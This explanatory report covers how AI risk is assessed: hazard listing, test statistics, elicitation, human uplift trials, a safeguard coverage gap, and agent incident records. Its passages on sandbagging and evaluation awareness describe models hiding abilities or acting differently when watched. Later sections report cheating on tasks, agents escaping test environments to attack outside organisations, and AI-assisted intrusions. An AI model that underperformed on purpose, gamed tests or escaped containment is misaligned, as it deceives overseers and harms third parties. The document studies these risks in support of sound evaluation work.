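Wisakanto and colleagues start from the characteristics of the AI system, which they call aspects. Their aspect-oriented hazard analysis has four broad categories:

- Capabilities: what the system can do, such as plan or write code.
- Domain knowledge: what it knows about sensitive subjects, such as computer security or biology.
- Affordances: what its surroundings allow it to do, such as browse the web or run commands.
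- Impact domains: where harm could occur, whether to individuals, society or the natural world.

Assessors divide these into narrower aspects and examine each in three ways. In bottleneck analysis, they imagine one aspect at the highest level plausible for that system and hold everything else fixed. For the ransomware model, they might keep its skills the same and ask what it could do with unrestricted network access. Next, they look for harm from both competence and incompetence. The model might break into a practice's server as a criminal asked, or it might damage the server by mistake while helping an honest IT contractor. Then they consider aspects in pairs, because strong reasoning may be harmless until the system also has privileged access to a network. There are too many combinations of three or more to go through, so for those assessors rely on known threats and brainstorming.

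The method deliberately favours breadth over depth. Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. When they described their tool, it was an early version in initial user testing, so there is little evidence yet that assessors who use it find more hazards than others do.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, worry that listing scenarios systematically could produce an overwhelming number of them. They describe an attack by who carries it out (the actor), whom it is aimed at (the target) and how it is done (the vector). For cyberattacks, they take actors from a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states, targets from government lists of critical infrastructure, and vectors from a study of real attempts to use AI in attacks. These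 lists give 560 combinations of actor, target and vector.

They then discard implausible combinations, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded military target, and favour those that have been common in the past. They also include scenarios in which AI makes attacks more skilful or more numerous, or makes a new kind of attack possible. They would probably keep a scenario in which a criminal gang uses an AI-written program to lock a dental practice's files.

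Murray and colleagues break each remaining scenario into steps, much as in a fault tree, but they sometimes leave a step whole because splitting it can leave out ways it could happen. An expert who judges whether a criminal will get into the network can allow for routes that nobody has named. Splitting that step into an out-of-date program and a fake login page, as in the tree above, omits other routes, such as a guessed password or a dishonest contractor.

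Both methods can draw on catalogues of known risks. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real attackers use, includes phishing, and Wisakanto and colleagues show how an assessor could adapt that entry into a new one for AI-written messages tailored to each victim. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent catalogue for loss of control, manipulation, or chemical and biological weapons. The MIT AI Risk Repository covers a much wider range of potential and observed AI risks, though many of its entries overlap. Such a catalogue can help assessors notice risks they have overlooked, but it can't show which risks apply to a particular system, and its length doesn't indicate how much is missing.

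### The scenarios nobody listed

Suppose the developer of the ransomware model adds up the risk from every scenario on its list, finds that the total is below its limit and releases the model. Its decision rests on the premise that the list contains all the serious pathways, much as Anthropic maintains that its own list of threats is sufficient. But people use general-purpose systems in ways that nobody planned, and the systems can fail in ways that nobody listed. In symbols:

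Total risk = risk from listed scenarios + risk from unlisted scenarios

The second term cannot be negative, so leaving it out makes the total too low unless the assessors have overestimated the first term. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 22 experts, conclude that many current methods may in effect produce only a lower bound on the total. Assessors have no objective test of when a list is long enough. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, which has well-established catalogues of attacks.

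If a lower bound on the risk is already above the limit, the developer knows enough to hold the model back. The bound can also help in comparing safeguards. It is much weaker support for a decision to release, because scenarios missing from the estimate could push the total risk over the limit.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that a complete list of risks is impossible, but argue that working through every category gives structure to the search. An assessor who has listed nothing under "affordances", for example, knows to look there next. But a list can have entries in every category and still omit the worst scenario. The framework's project page, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, acknowledges that ready-made categories may narrow assessors' thinking and that unforeseen risks may be missed.

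Working back from the harm helps somewhat here, because there are fewer kinds of harm than routes to them. The offline copy protects the practice's access to its records however the criminal gets in, even by a route nobody has listed. For loss of control, the nearest equivalent is a dependable way to shut the system down, but it may be unclear whether one exists.

Another way to find missing scenarios is to have outsiders challenge the list. Murray and colleagues tested one of their expert reviewers by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but noticing that a scenario is missing is harder than checking numbers already provided.

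If two teams search for hazards separately, their lists could be used to estimate how many hazards both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two teams each find 20 hazards and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40. Together they have found 30, so about 10 are still missing. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Teams that have read the same papers will probably overlook the same hazards, and the true number missing will then be higher than the estimate.

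Assessors can also add a reserve for scenarios they have missed, as Kaplan and Garrick did with their "other" category. Wisakanto and colleagues likewise recommend an ample buffer for unknown risks. But assessors have little evidence for how large the reserve should be. If the listed scenarios come to $40 million of expected damage a year and the limit is $100 million, a reserve of $30 million would allow the release and a reserve of $70 million would prevent it. Developers could start to collect evidence by checking, after each real incident, whether it was on the list they made before release. If a fifth of the damage came from unlisted scenarios, a reserve of 5% would be hard to defend.

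## What tests of capability and behaviour can show

Once a scenario is on the list, assessors can test whether an AI system is able to carry out its steps, whether it tends to, and whether the safeguards would stop it. Each of these claims needs its own kind of test:

- Capability tests: testers give the system a task and check whether it succeeds. If the ransomware model breaks into a copy of a dental practice's network, it can break into networks of that sort.
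- Tests of behavioural tendencies: testers repeatedly put the system in a situation where it could behave well or badly, and count how often it does each. They might give a coding agent a job that it can finish sooner by exceeding its permissions. The count supports a claim about how often the agent oversteps in situations like that one.
- Adversarial testing of safeguards, or red-teaming: skilled people try to get past the refusals, filters and account checks. If they succeed, the safeguards have a hole. If they fail, the developer can claim that people with similar skill, time and access would probably fail too.

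A model that refuses to write ransomware may still be able to write it, so a low score from a model that refused most of the tasks is evidence about its safeguards rather than its skill. To measure capability, testers need a version of the model with the refusals removed, which the developer may decline to provide.

### Error bars

Suppose the ransomware model succeeds at 70 of 100 break-in tasks. Another 100 tasks of the same sort would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much scores vary in this way:

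Standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model succeeds at a rate p on n tasks, the standard error of that rate is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For a model that succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate runs from 61% to 79%. Ranges calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests. To halve the standard error, testers need four times as many tasks.

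The formula holds only if the tasks are independent. Suppose the 100 tasks are really ten tasks on each of ten networks. If the model cannot get past the firewall on one network, it will fail most of the tasks there, so the ten results contain less information than ten unrelated ones. Testers can correct for this with a clustered standard error:

Clustered standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

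Here m is the number of tasks per network, and ρ measures how similar the results on one network are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.3, the standard error rises to 8.8 points and the range widens to 53–87%.

The best-known set of tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, contains about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). To calculate error bars, METR draws families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and recalculates the result. It repeats this many times to see how far the results spread. Extra attempts at the same task narrow the error bars less than extra tasks do, because a model often gets the same result each time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90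 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose that testers send the ransomware model 300 harmful requests and it refuses them all. The first formula is misleading here because it gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that the safeguard never fails. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate at which 300 refusals in a row would still be unsurprising. If the model complied with a share p of such requests, the chance of 300 refusals would be (1 − p)^300, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. More generally, n independent trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

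A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

Even that would apply only to requests like the ones tested. If the 300 requests were ten requests with thirty wordings each, they might provide little more evidence than ten trials, and ten clean trials allow a failure rate of about 26%. Criminals also keep trying requests until one works and then reuse it, so a low failure rate on typical requests is little protection against them.

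### From a failed test to a missing capability

A developer that wants to release a model may argue that the model failed a test of some dangerous capability and therefore lacks it. The conclusion follows only if four premises are true:

1. The test measures the capability that matters.
2. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
3. The model tried.
4. The conditions of the test resemble those of real use.

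Psychologists say a test has construct validity when it measures what it is meant to measure. A multiple-choice exam on network security has poor construct validity as a test of hacking ability, since a model could answer every question correctly and still fail to break into a real network, or get many wrong and still succeed.

METR's time horizons are a more serious attempt to measure something that matters. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model try the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

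Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks that take a person about 1.2 hours or less.

METR's time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster than people do. METR compares its two-hour tasks to work that would take two hours for a new employee or freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with results that a computer can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it scored their work as a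 whole instead of by an automatic check.

The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

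How far the horizons carry over to ordinary work is disputed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons are 33 times the figure OpenAI has published for work inside the company and 41 times Google's. Those ratios are shaky because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of test scores instead of using METR's measurements. The direction of the gap is better supported, since OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

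Evidence from other domains also supports the time-horizon measure. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas including self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential growth, though the horizons differed widely. The trend is therefore easier to generalise than any particular horizon length.

For the ransomware model, poor construct validity could bias the result in either direction. A real dental practice may have an alert IT contractor, whom the test leaves out, so the score may overstate the danger. But the test also leaves out the criminal, who can help the model when it gets stuck and so do more harm than the score suggests. Only trials with human participants can measure the effect of that help.

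### Drawing out full ability

Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give. Poor elicitation makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists carefully written prompts and access to outside tools among the methods.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published research on AI capabilities, cites work by METR in which changing the elicitation method affected results on certain tasks far more than changing the model version did. Models that fail when testers ask them once, without tools, often succeed with better support. *Frontier Lag* finds that testing without such support is typical of the research literature, so a published failure may be weak evidence even about the model the researchers used.

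Elicitation also depends on computing power, because a model that can work for longer can try more approaches. In March 2026 AISI published results suggesting that tests with modest computing limits understate what models can do in cyberattack tasks. It then tested leading models with large computing budgets in several other fields. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that newer models gained more from the extra computing than older ones. It also reports that models need more tokens, the fragments of text they read and write, for tasks that take humans longer, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. If testers stop every attempt at ten million tokens, a model will fail nearly all the week-long tasks, even if it has the skill to complete them.

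Testers can get some assurance by raising the computing budget until the score stops improving. On a set of medical questions, the scores of every model that AISI tested levelled off within the standard budget, so more computing would probably not have changed the result. Extra computing helped most where a model could check its own work, for example by running an attack program to see whether it worked. A test with a small computing budget is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot hack. A plateau also applies only to the prompts and tools the testers used, and a better tool may raise the score again.

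AISI also recommends calculating the cost per success at several budgets. The cost starts high because a model with a tiny budget hardly ever succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money mostly prolongs attempts that will fail anyway. The lowest cost is useful for assessing risk as well as for saving money. If the cheapest successful break-in costs $50,000 in computing, a gang that expects a $40,000 ransom has no reason to use the model, but a hostile government might have one.

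### Whether the model tried

AI researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model deliberately performs below its ability. If a model hides a dangerous skill during testing, the developer may release it with too few safeguards. A model could sandbag because it has aims of its own, because of a mistake in training, or because someone trained it to deceive the testers.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions while the other three had harmless quirks that might look suspicious. A second team tried to identify the two sandbagging models. After 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, it classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly labelling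 all three harmless models as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still fewer than random guessing would get on average.

Restoring the hidden ability was much easier than detecting that a model was hiding it. After training on a single correct example of the test task, both sandbagging models returned to full performance. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability. This may not matter to a tester who only wants to know what a model can do, since the higher score is the relevant one either way. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to underperform on cue may be easier to restore than models that do so for reasons of their own. Their study was also limited to tasks with clear right answers and to two sandbagging models built from the same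 base model.

On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random should get about 25 right, with a standard error of 4.3. A score of 10, far below chance, would strongly suggest that the model recognised the right answers and avoided them. Psychologists use similar tests to catch patients who fake memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested small language models that were told to underperform, and they did not score below chance. They tended to favour answers in particular positions instead of avoiding the correct ones.

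The evidence about models that nobody has trained to sandbag is more reassuring. Taylor and colleagues think that basic monitoring would probably catch current models. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR had an AI system review the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. Such evidence directly supports the third premise, but it depends on the written reasoning accurately showing how the model reached its answers, and on the developer being candid.

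### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

The fourth premise fails if a model behaves differently in a test because it recognises the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of models being tested from 333 records of models in ordinary use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random record of ordinary use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

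These figures depend on details of the method. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in ratings of ordinary-use records came from differences between the models that produced them, since some models' writing looks more like ordinary use. They also had to choose different questions for different models, because wording that worked well on one could do little better than chance on another.

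A model may be able to recognise a test without tending to act on that recognition, so high recognition scores do not show that test results are wrong. Li and colleagues review several experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed models' safety-related behaviour. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% across contexts, and another in which models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

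Part of the disagreement may come from treating evaluation awareness as a single thing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments with 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which form of awareness was measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that a model's interpretation of the test matters, as the model may act differently if it thinks its skills are being checked rather than its ethics. If so, suppressing every mention of testing in a model's reasoning could remove harmless mentions along with harmful ones, and the overall rate of mentions would be a poor guide to whether the results are sound.

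Evaluation awareness is probably a bigger problem for tests of tendencies than for tests of capability. Earlier work cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* found that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. A model that recognises a break-in exercise still has to know how to break in, so if it tries and succeeds, it has shown that it can. But if a coding agent stays within its permissions because it recognises a test, its good behaviour doesn't show how it will behave in real use. Tests can also overstate bad tendencies, since a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that nobody will be hurt.

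### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of its tasks. It can then show that a model is capable enough to solve the hardest tasks, but it cannot set an upper limit on the model's capability.

METR's suite came close to this point early in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR employee, discusses the result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours (95% range 5.3 to 66 hours). The suite had only 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few hard tasks left, small analytical choices had a large effect. METR calculated that leaving out the tasks it had published would reduce the model's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. Fitting other reasonable curves to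 the data could lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The estimates were steadier for less capable models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reported that when METR enlarged the suite in January and recalculated the horizons of 14 models, most of the new figures fell within the old ranges.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tests public models on skills that could speed up AI research and concludes that those skills are growing fast but becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially and that the horizons in METR's original chart double every four months. At that rate, a model released six months after the last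 round of tests could handle tasks about three times as long, so a finding that models lack some capability goes out of date quickly.

Progress is harder to measure on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful, though newer models' designs had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

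A reanalysis suggests that METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large could put a model on the wrong side of a capability threshold set at a fixed number of hours.

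Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every few months, such a suite could be too easy for the best models within a year.

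A higher score does not show how much more dangerous a model is. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can usually rank models but cannot measure the distance between them, since a small increase in score may reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. Even a 1% success rate may be enough for a criminal who can attempt an attack a thousand times.

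### Why success is stronger evidence than failure

If a model breaks into a realistic network during a test, the assessor can conclude that it has the skill to do so, even if better prompts could have improved its performance. If the model fails, the assessor has to defend all four premises before concluding that it lacks the skill.

The difference shows up in a rough calculation. Suppose an assessor begins with even odds that the ransomware model can break into small firms' networks, and is 90% confident in each of the four premises. If the premises are independent, a model with the skill would reveal it in 0.9⁴ = 66% of such tests. Suppose also that a model without the skill would appear to succeed 2% of the time, by cheating or because it had seen the answers. The probability that the model has the skill is then:

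After a success: 0.66 ÷ (0.66 + 0.02) = 97%

After a failure: 0.34 ÷ (0.34 + 0.98) = 26%

The success is nearly conclusive, but after the failure there is still about a one in four chance that the system has the capability. To get that chance below 5%, the assessor would need to be nearly 99% sure of each premise.

The 2% chance that a model without the skill appears to succeed matters as well. In its review of GPT-5, METR detected many cases of cheating, and its staff now check suspicious successes by hand before counting them. If cheating raised that chance to 30%, a success would raise the probability that the model has the skill to only about 69%. Apparent successes therefore need checking too, but testers can inspect a record of what the model did. After a failure, they have to consider everything it might have done with other prompts, tools or motives.

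Testers can make a failure more informative by removing the model's refusals, training it on examples of the task, raising the computing budget until the score levels off and letting an expert help when it gets stuck. If the model still cannot complete even the easiest step, the four premises would have to be badly wrong for the conclusion to be false. If it narrowly fails the final step, a better tool or a model released a month later may be enough to complete it.

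The same imbalance affects the other two kinds of test. One successful bypass proves that a safeguard can fail, and one serious act of sabotage proves that an agent is capable of it, but a record without failures only sets an upper bound on how often they happen. As models demonstrate more dangerous capabilities in tests, developers can no longer argue that their systems lack the skill to cause harm, and must argue instead that safeguards will hold or that the system will behave well. For a model with a million users, a few hundred trials without a failure are far too few to establish either.

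## Evidence from human trials, incidents and everyday use

A criminal working with the ransomware model may achieve more than the model would alone, or he may misread its advice and fail. Researchers can measure the combined result with an uplift trial. They recruit volunteers, assign them at random to work with or without an AI model, give everyone the same realistic task and compare how many succeed. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in skill and motivation, so the researchers can attribute a large enough difference in results to the model.

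Human trials often report their results as a risk ratio, which is the success rate with an AI model divided by the success rate without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and 2 means it doubled the success rate.

### Trials in biology and cybersecurity

The largest trial in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that modelled the production of a virus. Everyone could search the internet. The 77 people in the AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The staff who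 judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Other results favored the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main analysis, which they had specified in advance.

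Trials using computer-based tasks have found much more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices models of about the same generation for biology tasks that needed no laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares published trials. It lists 57 novices for that study and reports that their accuracy with AI was 4.16 times the level without it. It also lists a controlled trial with uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, but gives no statistical test for those ratios.

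Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to notice a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Both groups in their trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. Their trial is more relevant to a beginner who would have to do the laboratory work himself, while the screen-based results may matter more for someone who has the manual skills but lacks the knowledge.

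*Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a trial of penetration testing, in which people look for weaknesses in a network with its owner's permission. The researchers matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and chose at random which member of each pair could use an AI coding agent. Matching helps a small trial because it keeps most of the experts from landing in the same group by chance. The researchers also ran the agent alone against the same target with the same budget, and it failed to get into any internal machine. That result shows little about what an experienced intruder could do with the agent's help, so an assessor who had no other evidence could underestimate the risk.

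### How a trial can miss a doubling

Suppose researchers ask 150 volunteers to break into a copy of a dental practice's network. Half of them have the ransomware model and half do not. Without the model 5% of people succeed, and the model really does double that to 10%. The researchers should therefore expect about four successes in one group of 75 and seven or eight in the other. The standard error of the difference is:

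√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 75 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 75) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points

A difference is usually considered statistically significant if it is larger than about two standard errors, which here is 8.4 points. The true difference is only 5 points, so chance would have to add another 3.4, which happens in about 21% of such trials. This percentage is the trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. In the other 79% of trials, the researchers would report no significant difference even though the model had doubled the success rate. They would need about 430 people in each group to raise the power to 80%.

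Active Site's trial ran into this problem. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given them 90% power. The tasks turned out to be far harder than they or the experts they surveyed had expected. They calculated afterwards that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. (Their figure for a doubling is higher than the one in the example partly because they tested only for improvement, which takes less evidence than testing for a change in either direction.)

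The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that AI had no effect. The range of 0.24 to 2.62 is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it, but it makes a tenfold increase very unlikely. The trial offers some reassurance to a developer that would add safeguards only if a model made novices ten times as likely to succeed, but it gives very little information to one that would act on a doubling.

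Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by recording partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did, or by having each person work both with and without AI, which is called a crossover design. *Helpful or Harmful* (2026), a trial of AI help for programmers who repair security flaws, uses a crossover design. Its researchers calculated that 60 participants would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect. A crossover would have been difficult at Active Site, because participants would have kept the laboratory skills they learned in the first eight weeks when they switched conditions.

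### How long a result stays useful

OpenAI released GPT-5 during Active Site's trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi (2026), Anthropic still cited the estimate of 1.4 times in August 2026, in a risk report that also covered its much newer Mythos 5 model.

Findings of little uplift go out of date faster than findings of large uplift, because a better model will probably help novices at least as much as its predecessor did and might help them much more. Users also improve, and people who are more used to AI may get more out of the same system. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work.

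Some differences between the trial and a real attack would remain even with a newer model. The volunteers didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their task easier than an attacker's. But they couldn't ask anyone for help or study at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

### Who uses the system, and behind which safeguards

Uplift is a model's effect on one person who has access to it. To estimate exposure, an assessor also needs to know how many people use the model, what kind of people they are, how they get access (through an app, a programming interface or downloaded weights), how much they use it, and what share of that use passes through safeguards. Developers hold most of this information for their own services, but nobody has it once people have downloaded a model's weights.

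Exposure is hard to estimate from the figures that companies publish. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Anthropic bans accounts for breaking any of its policies, including its restrictions on where people may use its models, so the total doesn't show how many of the banned users were dangerous. It also doesn't show how many dangerous users remain. Even the developer may not know who is behind an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortion gang that stole an access key from a company's software supplier and used it for about three weeks.

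A small gap in a safeguard's coverage can matter more than the safeguard's quality. Suppose criminals send the ransomware model 10,000 harmful requests a year through its public app, where a filter stops 99% of them and 100 get through. Suppose they send another 500 through a platform for contractors, where the filter is off and all of them get through. The total is then 600, six times what the developer believes, although fewer than 5% of the harmful requests came through the contractor platform.

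### The gap that Anthropic disclosed

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". The *Risk Report* (2026) lists the safeguards behind that rating, including classifiers, programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Anthropic wrote when it introduced the latest version of its safety policy that it had activated this level of protection for the relevant models in May 2025.

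Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where paid workers talked to its models and rated the answers. The company disclosed this in its second risk report, in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a warning. Outside vendors vetted the workers, and Anthropic conceded that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

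Anthropic then changed its February rating from "very low" to "low" because it had been wrong about exposure. It admitted that in February it had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. The models' abilities had not changed, and the classifiers performed as well as before where they ran.

Anthropic's evidence that nobody exploited the gap is fairly good. It had another of its models search the workers' side of the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from people whose job was to attack the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the search could only find misuse that the model recognised, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous biology as ordinary research.

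Anthropic also argued that harm was unlikely because most of the conversations were short. thezvi objects that an attacker may be missing only one piece of knowledge, which a single conversation could supply. Neither side has much data on how would-be attackers get stuck. After finding one gap like this, Anthropic also thinks it more likely that there are others it doesn't know about, and that inference is easier to accept.

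Coverage also matters for loss of control. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused commentary on the same document, notes that Anthropic's automated monitoring sampled only 0.2% of some kinds of internal traffic. At that rate, a single harmful action by an AI agent has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled.

### What incident records leave out

Uplift trials are of little use for assessing loss of control, because the danger is what a system does on its own. The closest thing to field evidence is the record of what AI agents have done wrong, and OpenAI added a good deal to that record in 2026.

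Fortune (2026) reported that in July, models OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI published a 37-page account in August, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis. Another episode became public only because outside researchers found it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they discovered roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. In a statement carried in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and promised a framework.

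OpenAI disclosed six more cases in September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October it published another four, including two that it classed as critical but did not discover or disclose until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

These cases are strong evidence that agents can get out of a test environment and affect unrelated organisations, but poor evidence of how often this happens. OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned agent activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). That is far more than the number of published cases, but one case can affect many organisations, so the two figures don't show what share of cases OpenAI has published.

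To calculate how often agents misbehave, an assessor needs to know how many times they could have done so. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents, or about one in 47,000. But the office of US Rep. Casar complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, period and types of test the runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents. Without those answers, an assessor can't tell whether the rate applies to the agents people use today.

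Collections of incidents depend on who chooses to disclose them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 of them from documents that Anthropic published about its own models. Ranking companies by that count would penalise Anthropic for reporting the most. Other databases rely on the press. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, is an AI-generated summary based on a news article. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that public information is not enough to explain such incidents because it omits private records such as the agent's reasoning and browsing history.

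### Whether AI made the difference

Ransomware victims may never learn whether their attackers used AI. The developer of the AI model is better placed to find out, and some developers publish what their investigators find. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group used AI agents for nearly all of the work of breaking into a software provider and taking more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers, in about 34 hours.

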